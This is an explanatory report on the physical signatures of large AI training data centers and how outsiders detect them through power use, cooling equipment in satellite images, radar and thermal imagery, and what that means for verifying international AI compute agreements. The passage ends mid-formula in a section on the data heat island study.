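# Physical signatures of large AI training runs and what outsiders can detect

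## What outside detection means and why computing leaves physical traces

Outside detection means finding large AI computing sites, and judging what happens inside them, without relying on their operators. Journalists and independent researchers use it to check what companies announce. Governments would need it to enforce several proposed international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone may put into an AI model, because they cannot enforce a limit against a site they cannot find. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish two violations that an agreement would have to catch: an unauthorized data center, and an unauthorized training run inside a known data center.

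Outside detection depends on signatures, which are observable physical or documentary traces that are more likely if a given facility or activity exists than if it does not. Examples include a row of industrial chillers or an application for a very large grid connection. Large-scale computing leaves many signatures, partly because of how developers train models.

### Why training needs so many chips in one place

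An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers, and it lasts weeks or months on many linked chips. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how the parameters should change to reduce the model's errors, pool their results and update the model. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, whether for users or inside a laboratory. Developers do both training and inference on AI chips, which are processors specialized for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

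One chip is far too small to train a large AI model. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that a model with 1.8 trillion parameters can take up 10.8 terabytes of memory during training. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip they analyze, has 80 gigabytes, so it would take 135 of them just to hold the model. Time is a harder limit than memory. They estimate that 100,000 H100s could repeat the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 in about four days, so one H100 would need about a thousand years.

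The chips also have to sit close together, because they exchange results at every step and the whole group waits for the slowest chip. Copper cable works up to about 3 meters and the cheaper optical links up to about 50. Links that reach beyond 2 kilometers cost ten or more times as much. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives these constraints as the reason conventional training takes place inside a single data center. Developers can also split a run across sites that exchange results only occasionally, but the exact overhead of doing so at frontier scale is unknown.

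The data center can be almost anywhere. SemiAnalysis' *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* points out that training tolerates slow connections to the outside world and does not need to be near a major city. It does need a lot of power, and it needs technicians for repairs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Some of the most common repairs, such as reseating an optical connector, are done by hand.

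### From electricity to heat

High-voltage lines carry electricity to a large site, where a substation and further transformers step it down to the voltages that servers use. Inside the chips, the electricity switches transistors and moves data along wires. None of this stores energy or does lasting mechanical work, so nearly all the energy that enters the building turns into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore puts the heat load of a site that draws about 10 MW at about 10 MW.

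Operators have to remove that heat or the chips will overheat. They blow it into the air with fans, evaporate water to carry it off, or pass it to a body of water such as the sea. Engineers call this heat rejection. At modern AI data centers the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, so an observer who can identify and count the units can estimate the site's power. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how that research group sizes data centers, describes one exception, Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

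Cooling equipment also uses electricity, so a site has two power figures. IT power is what the servers and network equipment draw, and facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

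Patel and Nishball's figures for 100,000 H100s give a sense of the quantities:

| What the figure includes | Power per chip | Power for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| The H100 chips alone | 700 W | 70 MW |
| The rest of each server | about 575 W more | about 128 MW |
| Storage, switches and other IT equipment | about 10% more | about 140 MW, which Patel and Nishball put at roughly 150 MW |
| Cooling and losses | about 20% more | about 181 MW |

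The last row follows from their estimate that the cluster would use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 181 MW. Over a 90-day run, 150 MW of IT power comes to 324 gigawatt-hours (150 MW × 24 hours × 90 days), and the whole facility would use about 392. By Parshall's figure of 1.2 kW for an average American household, the site would draw about as much power as 150,000 homes. A real run would probably use somewhat less, since Parshall finds that H100 servers draw about 80% of their rated power in practice. The example is otherwise realistic. Colossus 1, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by September 2024, and Epoch AI puts its IT power at that date at 139 MW.

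Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest known AI data center by power in Epoch AI's current ranking. It has 1,037 MW of IT power, about seven times as much as the 2024 example. More power does not always mean more computing capacity, because chips differ in efficiency. Researchers compare sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 at a stated number format (8-bit in Epoch AI's case). New Carlisle has 818,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, has 1,112,000 on only 946 MW. Colossus 2 therefore uses about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1.3 kW at New Carlisle and 1.5 kW in the 2024 example. Someone who knows a site's megawatts but not its chips could easily misjudge its computing capacity by half.

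### Five questions about a site

An observer may want to know whether a site exists, what its capacity is, how active it is, what workload it runs, and for whom. Capacity is the most power a site could draw or the most computing it could do. Activity is how much of that capacity is in use at a given time. The workload is the kind of computing, such as training, inference, or something unrelated to AI like cryptocurrency mining. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one rarely answers the next.

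Colossus 1 is a good case, because so much about it is public. The site plainly exists; xAI built it inside a former Electrolux building in 2024. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents. Neither number gives its activity. Large AI data centers typically average 60–80% of their capacity, Epoch AI reckons, because of idle time and maintenance, and even a measured power draw would say little about how much useful computing takes place. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* describes an internal memo that put xAI's useful computing at about 11% of what its roughly 500,000 GPUs could theoretically deliver. (A researcher at a rival told the reporter that most of xAI's competitors struggle to pass 40%.)

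In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the site's capacity from SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. Epoch AI examined a satellite image from June 15 and found no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels next to the facility. Outsiders learned of the new tenant because Anthropic announced it. The announcement does not fully settle whether the site is used for training or inference. Anthropic said the capacity would go to improving service for Claude's paying subscribers, which suggests inference, but it also said that it both trains and runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, among other chips.

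The capacity and workload of Colossus 2 have been harder to determine. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the supposedly one-gigawatt site appeared in satellite images to have only 350 MW of cooling. By June Epoch AI counted enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power. The site also runs at least two workloads. According to SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, quoted in Willison (2026), the company is training its Grok 5 model there, and Anthropic rents capacity across both Memphis sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists a third user, Cursor.

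### Who is looking

An observer's access largely determines how many of these questions they can answer. The public can buy satellite images and read permits, news reports and company statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on permits and company publications alone, and recommends imagery as an independent check. Epoch AI has used this mix of sources to catalogue sites that it estimates held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. These sources provide good evidence of a site's existence and capacity, but much weaker evidence of its activity.

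A utility or a local government has better records. It handles applications for grid connections and building work, and the utility also measures the site's electricity use, which is direct evidence of activity. Utilities have long dealt with customers who try to avoid notice. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, the power company of British Columbia, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with meter readings further down the line to locate cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kW, thousands of times less than the cluster in the example above, yet BC Hydro cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

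A foreign state may have no such records, but it has satellites, intelligence services, and trade and financial data, which Wasil and colleagues group under the arms-control term "national technical means". Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 MW without the host country's cooperation, though they admit that this threshold rests on a single open analysis. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but the host country can close its airspace to them. The levels of access overlap somewhat. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state might obtain another country's grid data through espionage.

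An inspector needs permission to install a meter at the site, but gets the best view of the workload there. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose a power meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second, whereas ordinary smart meters record every 15 minutes or every hour. At that speed, an inspector could look for the iteration cadence, the roughly once-a-second rise and fall in power as a training run alternates between computing and communication. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them. They have not yet tested it on measurements from a real data center.

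Meter readings don't show which customer is using a site. At every level of access, that information comes mostly from contracts, filings and people who disclose it.

### False alarms and base rates

Searches from outside usually have to cover many innocent buildings, and a test that sounds accurate can then be nearly useless. Suppose that 20 hidden data centers stand among 100,000 buildings, and that a test flags 95% of the data centers and 1% of the other buildings (its false-alarm rate). The test will find 19 of the 20 data centers, but it will also flag about 1,000 innocent buildings. The chance that any one flagged building is a data center is 19 ÷ (19 + 1,000), or just under 2%. The chance is this low because the base rate, the share of data centers among all the buildings, is only 1 in 5,000.

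The same test produces far fewer false alarms on a shorter list. If all 20 data centers draw more than 10 MW, and only 80 other buildings in the area do, the searcher needs to test only those 100. The test then flags 19 data centers and about one other building. Size also helps in real searches, because fewer other buildings resemble a large data center. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW data center needs only about 2,000 square meters, so a bank of cooling towers beside a building that small ought to stand out.

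Real false-alarm rates are hard to know in advance. Parshall considers a simple test for hidden computing, a heavy electrical load that hardly varies between day and night. Among 796 buildings with measured data and an average load above 50 kW, six had such a profile, or about 0.8%. In a model designed to represent all US commercial buildings, the rate was about 0.002%. The model contains about 492,000 buildings of that size, so the test would flag about eight of them at the lower rate or about 3,700 at the higher one. The measured buildings are a convenience sample and may well overstate the rate. Even 3,700 follow-up visits might be manageable for a government, since the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

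Repeating a test adds false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues set their test to flag 1% of five-minute windows in which no training is happening. A day has 288 windows, so a site that runs only inference would set off about three false alarms a day. They therefore pool the evidence from successive windows before flagging a site, which lowers the false-alarm rate for the whole run to about 0.1%.

Pooling reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when an innocent site consistently resembles a guilty one. Kimpson and colleagues caution that their method detects a regular cycle in the power draw, not training itself, and that large batches of inference may produce a similar cycle. A site running such batches could trigger the test in many windows, and longer monitoring would make the inspector more confident of the wrong answer. Cryptocurrency mines pose a similar problem for anyone who searches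 by steady power use. The US government has identified 137 of them in the country, some as large as 500 MW, and an observer needs other evidence to rule them out.

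## Buildings and cooling equipment in satellite images

Satellite images are often the first evidence that outsiders can collect without anyone's permission. Most are optical, meaning that they record reflected sunlight, like a photograph. Optical images show a data center's building and the machinery around it, but not the chips inside. An analyst can estimate the site's power from the cooling equipment in the images.

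### What an image shows at each resolution

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land every few days, and anyone can download the images for free. Their resolution, the width of ground that each pixel covers, is 10 meters. A data center covering 100,000 square meters fills about 1,000 pixels, which is enough to show when builders clear the land, lay roads and finish the roof. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a webinar on free imagery, demonstrates the simplest use, comparing two images of the same place taken a year apart. Epoch AI has measured the land area of several AI campuses, including Colossus 1, in the same way.

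To see equipment, an analyst needs sharper images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution image costs anywhere from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Older ones are often free on Google Earth. The fans on the cooling towers at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 meters across, and they give a sense of what the extra detail buys:

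| Width of one pixel | Pixels across a 5.5 m fan | What an analyst can usually make out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | about half of one | Cleared land, roads, the outlines of large buildings |
| 50 cm | 11 | Substations, rows of generators, large cooling fans |
| 30 cm | 18 | The number of fans on each cooling unit |

Some cooling units have many fans that are much smaller. Christina Krawec, the imagery analyst who wrote the Federation's study, finds that these fans can generally be told apart only at resolutions better than 30 cm.

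### Telling a data center from a warehouse

The main building of a data center is not very distinctive from above. It is large, with a flat and often pale roof, and so are many warehouses and factories. Epoch AI therefore looks for three other features that together mark a modern AI data center:

- Cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, usually in the form of rectangular units with fans on top. The fans sometimes look like dark holes.
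- Backup generators, which supply power if the main source fails. They look like long boxes in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks, and they lack the fans of cooling units.
- A substation nearby. In the United States this is usually a gray slab with transformers and cables on top. In China it often sits inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out, and operators in the United Arab Emirates may also put theirs indoors because of the heat.

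A warehouse usually has trucks and loading bays along its edges, where a data center has machinery. Factories are harder to rule out because they may also have their own substations and cooling towers. But a factory has less reason to line its walls with generators, while a data center often has enough of them to power its whole load. Krawec calls these patterns guidelines rather than strict rules. For example, a substation beside a data center may serve a neighbor, and some sites get their power from a plant outside the image.

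The three features are also better for identifying data centers than for telling which ones are used for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that AI data centers may have distinguishable cooling, partly because some of the newest chips need liquid cooling. But some H100s are air-cooled, and the report says a government could probably hide the difference fairly easily.

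Knowing a company's data center designs can help identify a site when the general features don't. Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county until it found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's cooling model estimates power from images of cooling equipment. The analyst first identifies the type of cooling. A cooling tower has a few large fans and passes warm water through moving air, where some of the water evaporates and carries heat away. An air-cooled chiller uses a refrigerant and blows air over coils, so it needs many small fans (each unit at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 24). The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the fans' diameter and the unit's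 floor space where the image allows.

The next step is to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical relationship between these visible features and cooling capacity, with separate versions for chillers and towers. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

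Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also removes. The equipment's capacity should therefore be somewhat larger than the IT power, but still smaller than the facility power. Suppose a building has ten 10 MW cooling units, a cooling overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.2. Its IT power would be 100 ÷ 1.1, or about 91 MW, and its facility power about 109 MW.

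One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. From these the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. Epoch AI could check this figure, because a permit document for the site gives the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit therefore implies 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, within 1% of the estimate from the image. (The convention amounts to assuming that the tower cools the water by about 5.6°C. If the real figure is different, the heat changes in proportion.)

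The match is impressive, but it only tests the step from fans to cooling capacity. At a peak PUE of 1.2, Epoch AI's default assumption for Google, 210.5 MW of cooling should correspond to at least 175 MW of IT power. Yet *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, puts each building at 79 MW. The entry doesn't explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for chips that draw more power. If so, an observer who relied on the cooling equipment alone would have overestimated the building's IT power more than twofold.

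### How large the errors are

Epoch AI believes that 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, there is about an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW. The manufacturers' specifications would allow larger errors, because the same cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it.

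Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The model was almost exactly right for the two sites whose actual cooling capacity Epoch AI could obtain. For sites with some other reference figure, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons probably make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before the adjustment.

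The figures also depend on identifying the cooling type correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook the units for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW. It recognized that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Evaporating water removes much more heat than blowing air over dry coils, so counting air-cooled units as evaporative towers gives far too high a total. A similar mistake could go unnoticed at a site where the result was too high but still plausible, unless the analyst had a permit or a company statement to compare it with.

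The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Satellite images still show a large building, and perhaps generators, but Epoch AI has to estimate the building's power from other evidence. It expects the design to become less practical as AI equipment uses more power in the same space. For now, the exception matters because Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centers.

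Colossus 1 in Memphis is harder to assess than Omaha because it uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. In a Federation of American Scientists study, Krawec reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and considers this consistent with the published figure of 300 MW. It is, but a range that wide would also be consistent with 250 MW or 450 MW. The study is also not an independent test of the method, since Krawec had worked on Epoch AI's image analysis as a research fellow. The cooling equipment showed that Colossus was a very large site, but outsiders needed the local utility's statements about its substations to make a more exact estimate.

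### Construction dates and company announcements

Images taken months apart can show how quickly a site is growing, which is what satellites do best. Construction changes large areas of ground in a predictable order, from clearing and foundations to the steel frame, roof and cooling equipment. Construction also briefly exposes the inside of the building, and Krawec suggests that an analyst could use images of the foundations to estimate how many rows of server racks the finished hall will hold.

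The most detailed example in the study is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, which agrees with the announcement. A sharper image from May, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards there.

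Khazna's next claim matched the images less well. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in late August. Krawec concedes that the company may have meant something else by the phrase. The schedule in the original announcement is harder to excuse, because it promised an operational data center by the third quarter of 2025, and images show that the main building still lacked part of its frame midway through that quarter. By April, Khazna was giving December 2026 as the completion date for an "initial project phase".

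When a finished building begins to operate is harder to date. Epoch AI often has to infer it from the state of construction. It counts the first building at Omaha as operational from April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. It counts the third from June 30, 2026 because an image from mid-May showed little work left to do. Either date could easily be off by some months.

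Sometimes an image gives better evidence by showing that the fans are spinning. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different instants, so a moving object leaves colored fringes in the image. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes such fringes on many cooling fans, along with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two of the site's buildings are running. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* uses the same effect to judge that a building in Virginia is operational. But spinning fans do not always mean that chips are running. In Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, a few fans show the fringes while construction continues around them, and Epoch AI still counts the site at 0 MW. The builders may have been testing the equipment.

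The fringes are evidence that a fan is turning, but analysts can't determine its speed, so they can't tell how hard the data center is working. Cars are even weaker evidence because, as Krawec points out, they only indicate that staff are probably on site.

### Doubts about satellite imagery

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who had surveyed the data center industry, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to Krawec, their main reason was that an analyst would struggle to determine from the images the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. Krawec replies that images can still provide an independent check on construction and a broad estimate of capacity.

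Both positions seem right, because they concern different quantities. The cooling model partly resolves the objection about power, although it estimates capacity rather than consumption. The objection about chips still stands, because Epoch AI usually infers the chips in a building from its owner and opening date, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold.

At Omaha, the estimate of computing capacity depends largely on which chips Epoch AI assumes are in each building. Epoch AI estimates that the first three buildings each have 79 MW of IT power, but that the first has the computing capacity of 40,000 H100s, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000, because Google's newer chips do more computing per watt. If Google had filled the third building with the same mix of chips as the second, the images might look the same, and the estimate for that building would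 be more than twice its true capacity.

Researchers studying international agreements also ask whether satellites can find undeclared data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says most data centers are easy to identify in images, but some may be underground or inside other industrial facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, is more optimistic about finding large sites. It says that even public images show the power lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable amounts of electricity, and that probably no large data center currently gets its power through buried lines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images with inspections of suspect sites.

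These arguments are reasonable, but they mostly concern what is visible at a site once someone looks there. Searching a whole country is harder. Krawec doubts that analysts can reliably identify even very large data centers without prior leads, since the buildings may be too generic. Epoch AI usually begins with a news report, a company announcement or a database, and then uses images to find the exact location. It has found some sites by chance, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers it discovered while looking for a Meta one in New Albany, Ohio, though New Albany was already a promising place to look.

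The most direct test of such a search used a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. This result fits what is known about cooling equipment. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW, and a 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

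Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many facilities above 10 MW the sample included, and a perfect score means little without that number. If there were only ten, a classifier that misses a quarter of such sites would still have about a 6% chance of finding them all. With a hundred, the chance would be almost zero. They also don't report how many other buildings the classifier wrongly flagged, which is a more serious omission for a search, since a program that labeled every building a data center would also find all the large ones. The operators of the sites in the test may not have been trying to hide them. The 10 MW threshold is therefore best read as a rough guide to the size below which data centers begin to look like other buildings. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts at about 6 MW, would fall below it.

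### Radar images under cloud

Clouds, smoke and darkness interfere with optical images. Over a rainy region, an analyst may wait weeks for a clear view, and more frequent satellite passes may not help if the cloud persists. The Center for Progressive Reform therefore uses the clearest image from a 30-day window. That works well enough for a building that takes two years to construct, but a month's delay could matter to an inspector checking whether a site has just installed its cooling equipment.

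Radar satellites work at night as well as by day because they send out their own microwave pulses and record the echoes. The waves are typically a few centimeters long, thousands of times the width of a cloud droplet, so they pass through most cloud with little loss. An ordinary radar antenna small enough to fit on a satellite would give a very blurred picture from orbit. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces a sharper one by combining the echoes that the satellite collects as it moves, as if they came from a single antenna many times longer.

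A radar image shows how strongly surfaces reflect the satellite's pulses back toward it. Smooth pavement and flat roofs look dark because they reflect most of the energy away. Metal edges and corners send much more of it back, so steel frames, fences and rows of equipment tend to look bright. By comparing images from two dates, an analyst could spot a new frame or new machinery beside a building, even if the sky had been overcast throughout.

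Radar is less suited to the cooling model. Its images have no natural color and contain a grainy interference pattern called speckle, and tall objects appear to lean toward the satellite. An analyst might well detect a row of new cooling units in a radar image but fail to tell chillers from condensers, which is the kind of mistake made at Fairwater. An optical image from a single clear day could show which type they are, and analysts could then use radar to track later construction.

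There is little evidence on how well synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works for data centers. Krawec's Federation of American Scientists study lists SAR only as a subject for future research. Teague and colleagues assess it for data centers on the seabed, and expect both radar and optical images to be most useful during construction and maintenance. An operator would then need shipyards to build the pressure vessels and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cables. Ships show up well in radar images because their metal appears bright against the darker sea.

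## Heat seen in thermal infrared images

Cooling equipment visible in ordinary satellite images is evidence of a data center's capacity. Thermal infrared images might also reveal its activity, since nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. Companies that sell these images already tell investors and regulators that they can track data center activity from orbit. The main difficulty is that thermal sensors detect radiation from surfaces, while most of a data center's heat leaves in moving air.

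### What a thermal sensor measures

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and it emits more as it gets warmer. At everyday temperatures the emission is strongest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometers (µm), roughly 20 times that of visible light. A thermal sensor measures the radiation that arrives from each patch of ground, and software converts the measurement into a temperature. The conversion depends on the surface's emissivity, which is the radiation it emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature:

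Radiated power per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

The temperature is in kelvins and the power in watts. Suppose a data center rejects 100 MW through cooling equipment with 10,000 square meters of surface facing the sky. The surroundings are at 27°C (300 K), the equipment is 10°C warmer, and its emissivity is close to 1. By the formula, the equipment radiates about 64 watts per square meter more than it would at the temperature of its surroundings, or 0.64 MW in total, which is less than 1% of the heat leaving the site. If the operator doubled the computing and ran the fans fast enough to keep the surfaces at the same temperature, the thermal image would hardly change.

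### Landsat, ECOSTRESS and SatVu

Anyone can download thermal images from the US government's Landsat satellites and from ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. SatVu, a British company, sells much sharper ones.

| Sensor | Width of one pixel | Wavelengths | How often it can view a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 10.6–12.5 µm | Every 8 days between them, usually at about 10 a.m. |
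| ECOSTRESS | About 70 m | 8–12.5 µm | Every few days, at varying hours of day and night |
| SatVu's HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 3.7–5 µm | When a customer orders an image and the orbit allows |

Pixel width matters because the sensor averages everything inside each pixel. Cooling equipment that is 10°C warmer than its surroundings and covers 5% of a Landsat pixel raises the temperature of the whole pixel by about 0.5°C (10 × 0.05). Landsat can detect a difference that small, but a patch of damp soil or a different roof could easily cause one too. Friedland (2025) outlines a data center in Atlanta on a Landsat thermal image. This is a reasonable use of 100-meter pixels, which can show where a large building is in its neighborhood but can't separate its chillers from its roof.

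The equipment in this example covers 500 square meters, or about 40 of HotSat-2's pixels, and a pixel entirely on the equipment can show the full 10°C. Smaller objects still blur together. One of the 5.5-meter fans at Google's Omaha site would be less than two pixels across, and several of the small fans on an air-cooled chiller might share one pixel.

Teague and colleagues point out that HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave infrared, at shorter wavelengths than the other two sensors. A small telescope can produce a sharper image at these wavelengths, and emission also rises more steeply with temperature. Near 27°C, warming a surface by 1°C increases its emission by almost 4% in the middle of HotSat-2's range, compared with about 1.5% at 11 µm. But sunlight also contains some mid-wave infrared, so daytime images mix reflected sunlight with the heat the surface emits, a problem that night images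 avoid.

SatVu can't yet watch a site continuously. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, failed in December 2023 after about six months. HotSat-2 launched in March 2026, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. HotSat-3 is also in orbit, and SatVu released the satellite's first images in December 2026 (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026). The company plans seven satellites and expects them to view any building several times a day, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*. A competitor, Hydrosat (2026), has announced a thermal constellation with daily coverage.

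### How heat escapes notice

The warm air above a cooling unit is nearly invisible in thermal images, because engineers design thermal sensors for wavelengths at which air is nearly transparent so that the ground is visible. Carl Salvaggio, an imaging scientist who tried to measure cooling towers from the air, said in RIT's *Remote Technology Sees Through Ice, Snow and Hot Air* that "you can't see hot air". His team tried to work backward from the temperatures of the fan blades, supports and motors.

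Even the exact temperature of the exhaust air would not be enough to work out how much heat is being removed. The heat that air carries away is proportional to its mass flow multiplied by its rise in temperature. A fan that moves 100 kilograms of air a second, warmed by 10°C, removes about 1 MW. One that moves 50 kilograms a second, warmed by 20°C, removes the same amount but would look hotter in a thermal image.

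Evaporative cooling conceals even more of the heat, because much of it goes into evaporating water instead of warming the air. On a hot, dry day, the exhaust from a cooling tower can be cooler than the air around it. If the vapor condenses into a visible plume, its droplets emit and absorb infrared, partly masking the tower. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (2009) treats the plume, the tower's materials and its internal shape as separate influences on the radiation that reaches the sensor.

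Other misleading effects have nothing to do with the cooling system:

- Sunlight heats dark roofs and pavement, which can stay warm well into the evening.
- Bare metal has a low emissivity, so a warm metal roof can look cold. In a night test flight over the docks at Birkenhead, England, eoPortal identifies the darkest objects as probable metal-roofed buildings, while small lakes appear bright because water cools slowly.
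- Wind cools exposed surfaces, so the same equipment at the same load may look cooler on a windy night.
- Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared, and a sensor above it measures the cloud's temperature instead.

A thermal satellite can work at night, but unlike radar it needs a clear sky. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a SatVu marketing page for investors, claims that the company's oversight works "regardless of weather", which is hard to reconcile with the effect of cloud.

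### The bitcoin mine at Rockdale

The best-known thermal satellite image of a large computing site shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released it on December 16, 2025, and described distinct heat on rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. The company said the image showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. Its statement didn't include the number of active chillers or transformers, their temperatures or the site's power draw.

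SatVu also described the image as showing "near-real-time activity", but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* concludes that HotSat-1 most likely took it in 2023, about two years before the image was released. SatVu had no working satellite in between. SatVu had not named the site's owner, but the article suggests that the site is Riot Platforms' 700 MW mine in Rockdale.

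If a company says that its whole campus is running but a thermal image shows that half of the chillers and transformers are cold, an investor has good reason to ask questions. The image can't identify the workload, however, because a chiller removes heat from mining chips and AI chips in the same way. Outsiders know that the Rockdale site mines bitcoin because its owner says so.

### A drone over Vineland

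Drones can fly low enough to examine individual cooling units. In March 2026, SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone monitoring of energy projects, flew a thermal camera over a data center that Nebius was building in Vineland, New Jersey. The plan called for six units of 50 MW each. Project data reproduced by SynMax listed the first two as operational, with start dates of October 2025 and February 2026.

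SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that drone images from March 9 showed cooling units installed across the first building's roof, all uniformly cold. SynMax concluded that the building was not yet energized. The second building was still steel columns and partly installed wall panels, so an ordinary photograph would have been enough to show that it wasn't running.

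For the first building, the thermal images did add information, because it looked complete in an ordinary photograph. They are strong evidence against a load anywhere near 50 MW but weaker evidence against a small one, since a few racks of servers under test might warm only one or two cooling units slightly. SynMax didn't publish the air temperature or a comparison image of a similar building in operation. If SynMax is right, the building started operating after March 9, but a later flight would be needed to determine how long after.

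SynMax had a commercial interest in the result. It sells these flights as a way to "cut through industry hype", and it had already predicted that the site would be late. The images may still be accurate, but a survey that found the building running on schedule would have done less to promote the service, and outsiders rarely hear about flights that find nothing unusual.

### The data heat island dispute

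If data centers warmed the land around them by a few degrees, analysts could use free, coarse images to detect when they start operating. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) reported warming of about that size. The study used land surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS sensors from 2004 to 2024, on a 500-meter grid. From a database of more than 11,000 data centers, the researchers kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas so that other city activities would not affect the results. After they removed problematic measurements, 6,733 data points remained.

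They averaged the temperatures by month, removed seasonal effects and compared each month with the months before it:

Rise in month *i* = temperature in month *i* − average temperature over the previous *k* months

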